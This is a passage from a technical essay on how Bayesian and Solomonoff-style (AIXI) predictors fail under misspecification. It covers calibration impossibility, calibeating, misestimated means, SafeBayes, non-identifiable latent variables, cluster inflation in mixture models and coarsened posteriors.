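Dawid doubted that any prior could guarantee calibration on every sequence, and in 1985 Oakes proved that none can, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. His proof makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast. When the forecast is at most 50%, the true chance is 50 percentage points higher. When the forecast is above 50%, the true chance is 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on 80% of days with a forecast of 30%, and on 30% of days with a forecast of 70%. The forecast never equals the true chance, so whatever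 the prior, the forecaster is miscalibrated at every probability it uses often enough.

A simpler version, which Belot credits to Oakes and to Dawid's reply to him, does not require chance. An opponent who controls the weather makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so the forecaster is not even high-low calibrated.

Against the agent with the 0.4 and 0.6 hypotheses, this opponent only has to alternate tails and heads. The agent's first forecast for heads is 50%, so the coin lands tails. The forecast falls to 48%, so the coin lands heads. This makes the weights equal again and the cycle repeats forever, so the agent's forecast for heads is 48% before every head and 50% before every tail.

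The same construction proves that no Bayesian mixture can have all corrections of its forecasts in its class. Consider a forecaster that gives rain a 75% chance whenever the mixture's forecast is below 50%, and a 25% chance otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecaster loses 0.415 bits per day, while the mixture loses at least 1 bit. If the class contained this forecaster, the mixture's regret against it would grow by at least 0.585 bits per day, which would violate the loss bound. For AIXI, the forecaster that corrects *M* in this way is therefore outside the universal class.

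### The sequence of less likely bits

The opponent can also use the construction that defeats every computable predictor against *M*. At each step, the opponent chooses the bit to which *M* assigns the lower probability given all the earlier bits, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. *M*'s total loss over *n* steps is therefore at least *n* bits.

But *M*'s class contains the fair coin, which loses exactly *n* bits on any sequence of *n* bits. If the fair coin has a prior weight of 1/1024, *M*'s total loss is at most *n* + 10. *M*'s losses beyond 1 bit per step therefore add up to at most 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence. Giving the actual bit a probability of 0.4 loses 0.32 bits more than giving it one half, so *M* can give the actual bit a probability of 0.4 or less on at most 31 steps, and 0.49 or less on at most 343. *M*'s forecasts thus tend to one half, even though the outcome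 to which *M* gives the lower probability happens every time.

The sequence passes every computable test of randomness. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on every bit at even odds, dividing her money between 0 and 1 in proportion to the probabilities that some hypothesis *h* gives them. After *n* bits she has 2ⁿ*h*(*x*) dollars. Dominance implies that *h*(*x*) is at most *M*(*x*)/*w*(*h*), and on this sequence *M*(*x*) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so she never has more than 1/*w*(*h*) dollars. Since no hypothesis in the universal class lets a gambler win without limit, the sequence is Martin-Löf random. In the long run, half of its bits are ones. The same is true of every third bit, of the bits that follow a one, and of the bits that any other computable rule selects on the basis of the earlier data.

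The fault appears only when outcomes are grouped by *M*'s own forecasts, using the right bins. Because the forecasts tend to one half, nearly all of them fall in a bin from 45% to 55%. Half of the outcomes in that bin are ones, so *M* looks calibrated there. Splitting the bin at exactly 50% shows that ones follow every forecast in the lower half and none in the upper half. No program could do this sorting reliably, because a gambler who could compute which bit *M* considers less likely would win every bet, and no such gambler exists for a Martin-Löf random sequence.

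### How much this failure matters

*M*'s forecasts on this sequence are correct in one respect. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proposes that a calibration test can define the objective probabilities for a single sequence. He shows that any two series of forecasts that meet his criterion must agree in the long run, so one can regard the values they agree on as correct. With computable selection rules, a constant forecast of one half passes the test on this sequence. *M*'s forecasts also tend to one half, and their only error is being on the wrong side of it.

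A small error of this kind can still be expensive. Suppose an agent may bet $1 at even odds on each bit and always chooses the one to which *M* gives the higher probability. If the fair coin's prior weight is 1/1024, the profits the agent expects from its bets sum to less than $7 over an infinite future, but it actually loses $1 at every step. An agent that bet only when it expected to gain at least one cent would be much safer, because it would place fewer than 700 bets in total.

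No physical opponent could carry out this construction, and the same is true of the sequence that keeps *M*'s beliefs swinging. By Solomonoff's theorem, AIXI is calibrated with probability one in any computable world. It is also calibrated for a coin with an uncomputable bias. The loss bound alone does not exclude worse failures on other uncomputable sequences. *M* might repeatedly assign a probability of 70% to events that happen half the time, as long as a smaller loss at other steps offset the extra loss.

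Computable forecasters have less protection, because a program only slightly more complex than the forecaster can generate outcomes that contradict each of its forecasts. The outcomes need not be tailored to a particular forecaster. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes an algorithm with access to random bits whose output, with probability close to one, contains a subsequence on which a broad class of computable forecasting methods all fail. This algorithm is a program, so its output follows a hypothesis in AIXI's class and *M* learns to forecast it correctly. Outcomes can also depend on forecasts when no one is trying to make the forecasts fail. If a traffic service predicts a jam on one road, drivers may choose another and leave the first road empty.

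Belot uses the string-extending game again to prove that failure is typical in his topological sense. Whenever it is the opponent's turn, she adds bits that contradict the forecasts until the average forecast is off by at least 25 percentage points, either on the days with high forecasts or on those with low ones. Since she can do this infinitely often, every forecaster, *M* included, is high-low calibrated only on a meager set of sequences. Earlier, the statistician Mark Schervish had shown that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. Dawid answered that any computable Bayesian gives those sequences a total probability of zero, and Belot intends his theorem to weaken this answer. As with posteriors that never settle, the dispute is over whether topology or probability is the right measure of what is typical. Belot sees no special problem for practical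 statisticians, because calibration in the infinite limit is remote from their work.

### Calibration through randomness

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that the impossibility argument fails if the forecaster may choose each forecast at random. Such a forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence, even if the opponent knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, as long as the opponent must settle today's weather before seeing today's random draw. Their result appeared in a technical report in 1991 and was published in 1998. Hart reports that journals repeatedly rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true".

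Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, it could announce the probability of rain under that strategy each day, rounded to a multiple of 10%. After enough days, the frequencies would match the forecasts to within about 10 percentage points. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each strategy. This does not generally imply that a single reply is good against all strategies, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem permits that step in any game with finitely many options, provided that the players may randomize. So some randomized method works against every opponent. Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/*N*, so 1,000 days suffice for 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 percentage point. The proof does not produce the method, but others have since constructed several.

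The forecaster needs very little randomness. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes a method by Sham Kakade and Foster that computes a forecast without randomness and then randomly rounds it to a nearby value. Rounding would also help with the sequence that contradicts *M*'s forecasts. An agent could use a coin flip to announce either 49% or 51% whenever *M*'s forecast lies between these values. The sequence does not depend on the coin flips, so in the long run half of the bits that follow each kind of announcement are ones, and the error falls to one percentage point. If the agent bets on the bit that the rounded forecast favors, it wins about half of its bets instead of none.

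This sequence, though, was designed to make *M* fail, not the rounded forecasts. V'yugin shows that if the forecasts stay on a fixed grid, an opponent who knows the probabilities with which today's forecast is drawn can keep the error from vanishing. The opponent makes it dry if the forecast is more likely than not to be above 50%, and rainy otherwise. If neighboring forecasts on the grid are at least Δ apart, the error keeps returning to at least about Δ/4, which is a quarter of a percentage point for forecasts in whole percentages. The error can vanish only if the grid keeps getting finer.

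### Why calibration is not expertise

Foster and Vohra's method needs no knowledge of meteorology, which shows how little calibration requires. A constant forecast of one half can be well calibrated but poor, as *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out. A common measure of overall quality is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. It splits exactly into two parts:

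$$\text{Brier score}=\text{calibration score}+\text{refinement score}$$

The calibration score is the average squared difference between each forecast and the frequency of the event on the days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. If rainy and dry days strictly alternate, a constant 50% forecast of rain has a calibration score of zero and the worst possible refinement score. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of rain before each rainy day and 100% before each dry day has the worst possible calibration score and perfect refinement. Anyone who notices this pattern can make the forecasts perfect by swapping 0% and 100%.

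This led Foster and Sergiu Hart to a goal they call "calibeating", which is to turn another forecaster's forecasts into new ones whose Brier score is no higher than the other's refinement score. The new forecasts then beat the old ones by at least the old calibration error, without losing any of the information in them. A simple method achieves this in the long run. Whenever the other forecaster says 70%, the new forecaster announces the fraction of previous 70% days on which it rained. This is the corrected forecaster from the loss argument, with the observed frequency in place of a fixed correction.

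The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, under which announcing one's true probability minimizes the expected penalty. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether these guarantees hold under other proper rules. The calibration guarantee holds under any bounded proper rule, because the calibration score under that rule is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary calibration score. If the ordinary score tends to zero, so does the score under any such rule.

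Calibration matters for decisions because every decision problem defines a proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss from acting on the forecast. Foster and Hart show that the calibration score under this rule equals the decision-maker's regret, which is how much better they would have done by always taking the best single action for each forecast value. Someone who uses calibrated forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella could not have done better in the long run with a policy such as "always take it when the forecast is 30%". The forecasts may still be too coarse to predict which of those days will be wet.

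Calibeating does not carry over in the same way from one bounded proper scoring rule to another. A counterexample uses ten days, five of them rainy. One forecaster says 20% on five days, one of which is rainy, and 80% on the other five, four of which are rainy. A second says 50% on six days, three of which are rainy, 100% on two rainy days and 0% on two dry days. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.30 against 0.32, but is slightly worse under the spherical rule, at 0.1757 against 0.1754. It therefore calibeats the first forecaster under the Brier rule but not under the spherical rule. The rankings differ because the two rules give different weight to a few certain forecasts relative to many moderately informative ones.

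Foster and Hart also show how to calibeat under all bounded proper rules at once. The method must track the combinations of its own forecasts and the other forecaster's, because meeting the two requirements separately, calibeating the other forecaster and being calibrated, is not enough. The simple method with running frequencies works for every rule whose penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast.

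Their theorems exclude log loss, because its penalties have no upper limit. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that log loss also splits into calibration and refinement, and AIXI's bound gives a similar guarantee for it. A program can simulate any computable forecaster that uses only the eleven probabilities 0%, 10%, 20%, ..., 100%, and replace each of its forecasts with one based on the running frequency, using Laplace's rule to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Over a million steps, the program's total log loss is at most about 220 bits higher than if it had used the final frequencies from the start. *M*'s total loss exceeds the program's by at most a constant, so *M*'s average log loss is, in the long run, no higher than the forecaster's refinement score. *M* therefore calibeats every such forecaster on every sequence, including the one on which *M*'s own forecasts are always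 on the wrong side of one half.

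## Wrong estimates of means

An agent whose forecasts are close to the true frequencies may still badly misjudge an average. Demski and Garrabrant correctly warn that without a true hypothesis, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. Log loss depends only on the probabilities the agent gave to the outcomes, while an average also depends on the size of the outcomes, which the loss bound does not take into account.

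### A rare payout

Suppose a machine pays *V* dollars with probability 0.01 at each step and nothing otherwise. The agent has two hypotheses, one giving a payout a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.05, each with a prior weight of one half. The excess loss of the first hypothesis over the truth is

$$0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.999}\approx 0.020$$

bits per step. The same calculation for the second gives 0.036. The 0.001 hypothesis therefore gains about 0.015 bits per step on its rival, though unevenly. Each payout favors the 0.05 hypothesis by 5.6 bits, and each step without one favors the 0.001 hypothesis by 0.07 bits. After 10,000 steps, the 0.001 hypothesis leads by about 154 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 57, and in the long run it gets all the weight. The agent then puts the mean payout at 0.001*V*, a tenth of the true value.

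If *V* is $100, the agent expects 10 cents per step instead of $1. If *V* is $1 million, it expects $1,000 instead of $10,000. The error grows in proportion to *V*, without limit. The log losses do not depend on *V*, and the agent's regret against the better hypothesis is at most 1 bit for every *V*.

The estimate of a mean can be badly wrong even when the excess loss is very small. If the true probability of a payout is *q* and the best hypothesis gives it *q*/10, the excess loss is about 2*q* bits per step. For a payout with a chance of one in a million, the excess loss takes about 500,000 steps to reach one bit, and the agent's estimate of the mean is ten times too low throughout. Rare events add little to the log loss because they seldom happen, but they can make up most of an average.

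### Values with a known limit

An upper limit on the values gives some protection. Let *P* be the true distribution, *Q* the agent's, and *v* a quantity between 0 and *B*. Pinsker's inequality implies

$$\bigl|\mathbf{E}_P[v]-\mathbf{E}_Q[v]\bigr|\ \le\ B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)}$$

with the KL divergence in nats, where one bit is 0.693 nats. The proof uses the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, the same measure as in the merging of opinions. To turn *Q* into *P*, one has to move this much probability between outcomes, and each unit moved changes the mean by at most *B*. The error is therefore at most *B* times the distance.

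It remains to show that the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to the event on which they differ most. Two coins with these biases have a KL divergence no larger than that of *P* and *Q*, because knowing only whether the event happened is no more informative than knowing the full outcome. As *b* moves away from a fixed *a*, the coins' divergence grows at a rate of |*b* − *a*|/(*b*(1 − *b*)), which is at least 4|*b* − *a*| because *b*(1 − *b*) never exceeds 1/4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(*a* − *b*)², which gives the inequality.

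For a fair coin that pays $1 on heads, the inequality limits the 0.4 hypothesis's error in the mean to 10.1 cents, and the actual error is 10 cents. The bound is much looser for rare events. For the payout machine, it is 0.084*V*, about nine times the actual error.

The inequality helps only if some hypothesis is close to the truth. The loss bound keeps the agent's average divergence from the truth close to or below that of the best-fitting hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be far from the truth. If its divergence is *D* nats per step, these two results do not rule out an average error as large as *B* times the square root of *D*/2. Once *D* reaches half a nat, the guarantee is worthless, because always guessing *B*/2 also keeps the error to at most *B*/2.

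### Wrong models that find the right mean

Some misspecified models estimate the mean correctly. Suppose an agent assumes that its data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but the true distribution has mean *m* and variance σ². The expected log loss in nats is then

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)+\tfrac12\bigl(\sigma^2+(m-\theta)^2\bigr)$$

The model's expected log loss is smallest at θ = *m*, whatever the true variance is and whether or not the data are normal. This is because its log loss is half the squared error plus a constant, and the mean minimizes expected squared error.

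A model with a different log loss may converge to something other than the mean. The double exponential distribution is centered at θ, and its log loss grows linearly with the distance from θ, so the best-fitting θ is the median. Suppose an agent uses this model to estimate the mean income in a town where the median is $30,000 and a few large fortunes raise the mean to $60,000. The model's mean and median are both θ, so the agent's estimate of the mean settles at $30,000. If the largest incomes doubled, the true mean would rise, but the estimate would not change.

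The favorable case extends to regression, in which an agent estimates how the mean of one quantity depends on others. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend Berk's concentration result to very large classes. As a result, a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal errors can still find the true regression function. Their theorem requires enough prior weight near the best-fitting hypothesis. It also requires that a limited number of groups cover the inferior hypotheses, and that every mixture of hypotheses within a group predicts worse than the best-fitting one.

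An agent that finds the mean may still misjudge how precise its estimate is. Bayesians often report a 95% credible interval, a range with 95% posterior probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, use the normal model with variance 1 as an example. After *n* observations, the model's 95% interval extends about 1.96/√*n* to each side of the estimate. To contain the true mean in 95% of datasets, it would have to extend 1.96σ/√*n*, where σ is the true standard deviation. If σ is 10, the agent's interval contains the mean in only about 16% of datasets. If σ is 0.5, it contains the mean in more than 99.9%. More data do not correct this, because both intervals shrink at the same rate.

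Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that similar errors occur in smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. In large samples, the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose width depends on how steeply the expected log loss rises around the best-fitting parameters. The spread of the estimates across datasets also depends on how much the slope of the log loss varies from one observation to the next. The posterior's width matches this spread if the model is true but generally doesn't if the model is misspecified, so the credible interval may then be much too narrow or much too wide.

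### Accurate data that spoil a regression

In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, Bayesian regression fails to find the mean even though its model class contains the correct regression function. In each model, the outcome *Y* is a weighted sum of some features plus normal noise with the same variance everywhere. The models differ in how many features they use.

In the simplest experiment, a fair coin decides how to generate each data point. After heads, *X* is a random number between −1 and 1, and *Y* is noise around zero. After tails, both *X* and *Y* are exactly zero. The correct regression function is zero everywhere, and even the simplest model contains it. The agent may also use powers of *X* up to the 50th. After 100 data points, it predicts with a curve that strays far from zero. It predicts well if it sees only the noisy points, so the roughly 50 points that lie exactly on the correct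 curve make its estimate worse.

In the main experiments of Grünwald and van Ommen, the agent can use up to 50 or 100 independent features, but only the first four affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. In the control version, the noise has a variance of 1/40 everywhere, as the models assume. In the misspecified version, all features and the outcome are zero at half of the points, and the noise at the other half has a variance of 1/20. Both versions therefore have the same average variance and the same best-fitting hypothesis, which uses those four features, the correct coefficients and a variance of 1/40.

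In the control version, Bayes' rule performed very well with either number of features. In the misspecified version with 50 features, its squared error, averaged over the first 100 data points and 30 runs, was about three times that of the best model. The agent was also overconfident, as its squared errors were larger than it predicted. It recovered slowly, and with 100 features it needed far more data to recover.

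Grünwald and van Ommen take this pattern as strong evidence that with unlimited features the agent would never recover, but they stress that finite experiments can't prove it. They also admit that they chose the data to cause problems, and an analyst who looked at the data would probably notice the many identical points. But a smaller effect remains when the easy points vary slightly. Giving all models equal prior weight made no difference, and several other standard methods for choosing the number of features, including cross-validation, also had severe problems.

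### A mixture that predicts better than its members

The result seems to contradict the loss bound. If a single regression hypothesis has an expected squared error of *R* and assumes a noise variance of σ², its expected log loss in nats is

$$\frac{R}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

A hypothesis with nearly the lowest log loss therefore also has nearly the lowest squared error. The bound ensures that the agent's total log loss is not much higher than the best hypothesis's. But the formula applies only to single hypotheses, and the agent predicts with a mixture of them.

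The mixture reproduces some of the variation in the noise, although each of its members has a constant noise variance. Models with many features fit part of the noise, so they underestimate its variance. Where all features are zero, each regression predicts only its constant term, which the easy points keep close to zero. The models' predictions are therefore similar there, and the mixture gives a narrow forecast around the right value. Elsewhere their predictions differ, which makes the mixture's forecast wider.

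This can compensate for poor estimates of the mean. Halving the standard deviation of a normal forecast doubles its density at the center, which saves 1 bit whenever the outcome falls exactly there. If the mixture saves 1 bit at every easy point, it can lose almost 1 bit at every noisy point, because its means there are wrong, and still have a lower total log loss than the best hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss allows a shorter encoding of the data.

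In one run, the mixture's log loss after about 90 data points was more than 30 nats, or about 43 bits, lower than that of the best hypothesis. Under the agent's own beliefs, the chance of such a lead over a hypothesis drawn from its prior is less than one in ten trillion. By the identity between regret and posterior weight, the lead also means that the agent has almost abandoned the best hypothesis, whose posterior weight is more than 2⁴³ times smaller than its prior weight. (With continuous parameters, this applies to probability densities.)

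Hypercompression of this kind cannot happen in a convex class, which contains every mixture of its members. The regression class is not convex, because a mixture of two normal forecasts can have two peaks, and no hypothesis in the class makes such a forecast. The class looks convex because the average of two of its curves is another of its curves. Making it convex would require adding all mixtures of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

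### Lowering the learning rate

Their repair, SafeBayes, reduces the influence of the data on the posterior. It raises the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$w_\eta(h\mid x)\ \propto\ w(h)\,h(x)^{\eta}$$

A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. With a rate of 0.4, ten observations change the weights as much as four similar ones would under Bayes' rule.

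The data must determine the rate, because the best value depends on the unknown truth. The obvious method is to choose the rate at which the mixture has the lowest total log loss. This fails because hypercompression lowers the mixture's log loss, so the method chooses a rate close to 1. SafeBayes instead measures how well a single hypothesis would predict if the agent drew it at random according to the current weights before each observation. It chooses the rate that minimizes the expected total

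$$\sum_t\sum_h w_\eta(h\mid x_{<t})\,\bigl[-\log_2 h(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr]$$

This total is low only when most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict well individually, because a single hypothesis cannot benefit from disagreement with the others. In the main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 rates between 1 and 1/256. A variant uses the hypothesis whose parameters are the posterior averages instead of a random draw.

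In the misspecified experiment with 50 features, SafeBayes chose a rate close to 0.4 in most runs and predicted much better than Bayes' rule. It needed about twice as many data points as in the control version to reach the same squared error, which is about the best one could expect when half of the points carry almost no information. In the control version, it did slightly worse than Bayes' rule.

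Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a low rate works by constructing a second class that does contain the truth. Let μ be the true distribution and *h*\* the best-fitting hypothesis, and replace each hypothesis *h* with

$$\mu\cdot\left(\frac{h}{h^*}\right)^{\eta}$$

For *h*\* itself, this is μ. If the rate is below a critical value, each of the other new hypotheses has probabilities that add up to at most 1, so Bayes' rule can treat it as an ordinary hypothesis. Applying Bayes' rule to the new class produces exactly the weights of SafeBayes, because the factors μ and *h*\* are the same for every hypothesis and cancel. The agent therefore learns as if realizability held, without having to know μ, but more slowly by a factor of about 1/η.

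A version of the loss bound still holds if the rate η is fixed in advance. An argument much like the original proof shows that the agent's regret against *h* is at most −log₂ *w*(*h*) divided by η. With a rate of 0.4 and a prior weight of 1/1024, the limit is 25 bits instead of 10.

The evidence from real data is mixed. Grünwald and van Ommen report an early test by another researcher in which Bayes' rule did somewhat better than a hybrid method on most datasets. The hybrid also performed poorly on their constructed data, so the test provides little evidence about SafeBayes itself. In the 2017 version of their paper, they cite later work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes did substantially better than Bayes' rule on several real datasets. A drawback of SafeBayes is that the rate it chooses depends on the order of the data, even when the order has no meaning.

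SafeBayes also helps only when the best-fitting hypothesis has the right mean. For the payout machine, an average that puts about 82% of the weight on the 0.001 hypothesis and 18% on the 0.05 hypothesis would have the right mean. But at any fixed rate above zero, the 0.001 hypothesis eventually gets all the weight, and a lower rate only delays this. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that misspecification causes some problems SafeBayes cannot handle.

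Another remedy is to weight the hypotheses by their error in the quantity the agent wants to estimate, instead of by log loss. Suppose the second payout hypothesis gave a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.05. Its excess log loss would be 0.013 bits per step, compared with 0.020 for the other hypothesis, which gives 0.001. The Bayesian posterior would therefore concentrate on 0.03 and overestimate the mean by 0.02*V*. An agent that weighted the hypotheses by the squared error of their means would settle on 0.001, where the error is 0.009*V*. The error in dollars is smaller, but the estimate is still only a tenth of the true mean. The agent also has to decide in advance which quantity it wants to estimate well, whereas a Bayesian normally uses one posterior for every purpose.

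### Means in the universal class

AIXI's class contains both the hypothesis that the payout has a probability of 0.01 and a short program that describes the regression data with their two kinds of points, so these two failures do not last in AIXI. When the world is computable and the values lie between 0 and *B*, Solomonoff's theorem and Pinsker's inequality together limit the total squared error of AIXI's estimates of the next value. If the program for the true environment is 500 bits long, the estimate is off by more than 0.1*B* on at most about 17,300 steps in expectation. This guarantee can fail in an uncomputable world. On the sequence that keeps *M*'s beliefs swinging, *M*'s estimate of the long-run share of ones also swings between almost 0 and almost 1.

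Even in a computable world, AIXI may take a very long time to learn the mean of a rare payout. If it assigns a payout a tenth of its true probability, it incurs about 2 bits more loss per payout than the true hypothesis, however rare payouts are. If the true hypothesis is a 500-bit program, the loss bound allows this underestimate to last for about 250 payouts. At an average of one payout per century, that is about 25,000 years.

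AIXI's estimate of a mean may not exist when the values have no upper limit. In 2007, Peter de Blanc proved that if an agent considers every computable environment compatible with its data, a computable utility function has well-defined expected values only if it is bounded. The proof assumes that the prior does not fall off faster than every computable function, which is true of the Solomonoff prior.

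The problem is that the values can grow much faster than the probabilities shrink. Suppose a machine has paid $1 at each of the first *n* steps, each time printing the amount in as many digits as it needs. For every whole number *k*, some program prints this record and then a payout of 2*ᵏ* dollars. The program has to specify *n* and *k*, which takes about 2 log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ *k* bits plus a constant. Its weight is therefore at least *C*/(*n*²*k*²) for some fixed positive *C*, and it adds at least

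$$\frac{C}{n^2}\cdot\frac{2^k}{k^2}$$

dollars to the expected next payout. These terms grow without limit as *k* increases, so their sum is infinite. Dividing the weights by the total probability of the record, as Bayes' rule requires, only makes the terms larger. The same argument works for any other unbounded computable quantity, because a program can search for an outcome whose value exceeds 2*ᵏ*. If the machine can also demand payments of any size, the positive and negative parts of the expectation are both infinite, and their difference is undefined.

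This happens even when the true hypothesis is in AIXI's class, as it is if the machine always pays $1. The probability that *M* gives to another $1 then tends to 1, but the expected payout is infinite after every finite record because no amount of evidence reduces the other programs' weight to zero. Merging of opinions does not prevent this, since it controls only the means of bounded quantities. AIXI usually avoids the problem because its definition restricts rewards to a fixed range. An agent that used *M* to estimate an unbounded quantity could still report a median, which would be $1 after a long record of $1 payouts.

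## Wrong estimates of hidden variables

An agent's later observations will reveal a mistaken estimate of an average, but they never include a latent variable, such as the illness behind a set of symptoms. The agent's log loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to what it observed. Demski and Garrabrant's warning about latent variables covers two problems. The first, which statisticians call non-identifiability, is that two hypotheses may predict exactly the same observations but differ in their latent variables, so no data can distinguish them, even if one is true. The second arises under misspecification, when no hypothesis is true. The posterior may then settle on a false value of the latent variable because that value compensates for an error elsewhere in the model.

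### Two rooms with the same readings

Suppose two programs each simulate a room with a thermometer. In the first, the thermometer is accurate. In the second, the room is always 5 degrees colder, but the thermometer reads 5 degrees too high. Both programs print the same readings, so their relative weights never change. If the second program is 10 bits longer, it will always have 1/1024 of the first one's weight. If the second program is the true one, an agent with only these two hypotheses will forecast the readings perfectly but stay 99.9% sure of a temperature that is 5 degrees too high, even though its hypothesis class contains the truth.

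Merging of opinions does not help, because it concerns future observations and the room's temperature is not one of them. A second thermometer known to be accurate would settle the question. Whether a latent variable is identifiable therefore depends on what else the agent can observe.

Data can also identify a latent variable only partially. This happens when researchers date the branches of an evolutionary tree, because fast change over a short time leaves much the same traces as slow change over a long time. In *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, King (2026) examined the age of the Indo-European language family, using data on related words. King drew 100 trees from the posterior, simulated new vocabulary data on each, and repeated the analysis with the real and simulated data together. The simulated families ranged in age from 6,000 to 13,000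 years, but every analysis put the age at around 8,000 years. The estimates were still well calibrated, because each analysis reproduced the distribution from which King had drawn the ages. King got the same result after replacing the real vocabulary with simulated data, which suggests that the limit does not come from a peculiarity of the Indo-European data.

### Clusters that multiply

Misspecification causes a different kind of error, which is easiest to see in clustering. A mixture model assumes that the data come from *k* groups, or clusters:

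$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\,\psi(x\mid\theta_j)$$

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of the data in group *j*, and ψ is a fixed shape, usually a normal bell curve. θⱼ sets its center and width. Biologists use such models to count cell types or genetic populations. The number of groups is a latent variable.

Suppose the data really form one group, but with a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The best-fitting bell curve then loses about 0.104 bits more per observation than the true distribution. Adding a second bell curve with the same center and a different width removes more than nine tenths of this excess. But it brings in three more parameters (a center, a width and a share), and each adds about ½ log₂ *n* bits to the loss after *n* observations. After 50 observations, the excess loss of a single curve is about 5 bits and the extra parameters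 would add about 8, so one cluster is still the better description. After 1,000, the excess is 104 bits and the parameters would add only 15, so the posterior favors two clusters. The small remaining misfit also accumulates, so the posterior eventually favors a third cluster.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the assumed cluster shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any fixed number of clusters tends to zero as the data grow. The theorem requires that mixtures of the assumed shape can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely, and that the prior gives positive weight to all such approximations. The shape must also meet some regularity conditions, which bell curves satisfy.

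The proof first uses a classical theorem of Lorraine Schwartz to show that the posterior concentrates on mixtures close to the true distribution. It then shows that mixtures of at most *k* clusters cannot come arbitrarily close to that distribution. If a sequence of them did and their parameters approached limits, the true distribution would itself be a mixture of at most *k* clusters, which it is not. If some parameters went to extremes instead, the corresponding bell curves would shrink to spikes, spread out without limit or move away from the data, and none of these helps approximate a smooth distribution. The same concentration that improves the agent's forecasts therefore removes the posterior weight from all mixtures of at most *k* clusters, so the agent gets the number of clusters wrong.

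Cai and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets of 50 to 10,000 points with one or two groups. The posterior concentrated on the correct number of groups when they were normal, but the number of clusters kept growing with more data when they were double exponential. It also grew when 99% of the points came from two normal groups and 1% from a double exponential source. That source was centered away from both groups, so a third cluster would have been reasonable, but the number grew past three.

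In data on gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells but more clusters in larger samples. A researcher with only 100 cells would have had good reason to trust a method that fails with more data. Setting a maximum number of clusters does not solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum. A more flexible cluster shape does not solve it either, unless it is exactly right. Cai and colleagues allow that the count may still be useful for a dataset of limited size if researchers account for how it depends on that size.

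### Coarsening the posterior

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a repair. They suppose that the model describes some ideal data *X*, and that the observed data *x* are a slightly corrupted version. Ordinary Bayesian inference assumes that *X* equals *x*. The coarsened posterior assumes only that their distributions are close:

$$\Pi\bigl(\theta\mid d(X,x)<R\bigr)$$

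Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *d* for the distance between the two distributions. The tolerance *R* is uncertain, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. If *d* is an estimate of the KL divergence, one can approximate the result by raising the probability of the data to a power:

$$w(h\mid x)\ \propto\ w(h)\,h(x)^{\alpha/(\alpha+n)}$$

Like SafeBayes, this method uses a power below one, but its power falls as the data grow. The *n* observations count for no more than α ordinary ones, however large *n* is.

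Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. The prior gives fairness a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over all other biases. Suppose the coin is fair but recording errors raise the share of heads to 51%. After 100,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million. With α = 1,250, which corresponds to a tolerance of about 2 percentage points, the coarsened probability is about 96%. If the share of heads is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.4%. In a clustering experiment with two skewed groups, the ordinary posterior favored more and more clusters as the data grew, while the coarsened posterior concentrated on two.

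The coarsened posterior never becomes fully certain, and it is more uncertain than necessary if the data are less corrupted than expected. The user must also choose the tolerance. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) object in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that the usual way of finding a suitable value requires dozens of runs of the inference algorithm. They add that the method has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations. According to *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023), distances other than the KL divergence make the calculation harder. The paper approximates one such case by reweighting the observations.

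A method that scores hypotheses by log loss alone could not replace the tolerance, because given enough data, the description with two bell curves predicts worse than the one with many. A user prefers the two-curve description only because it describes the groups better. The loss bound does not apply to an agent that forecasts with the coarsened posterior or with bagged weights.

### Long branches in evolutionary trees

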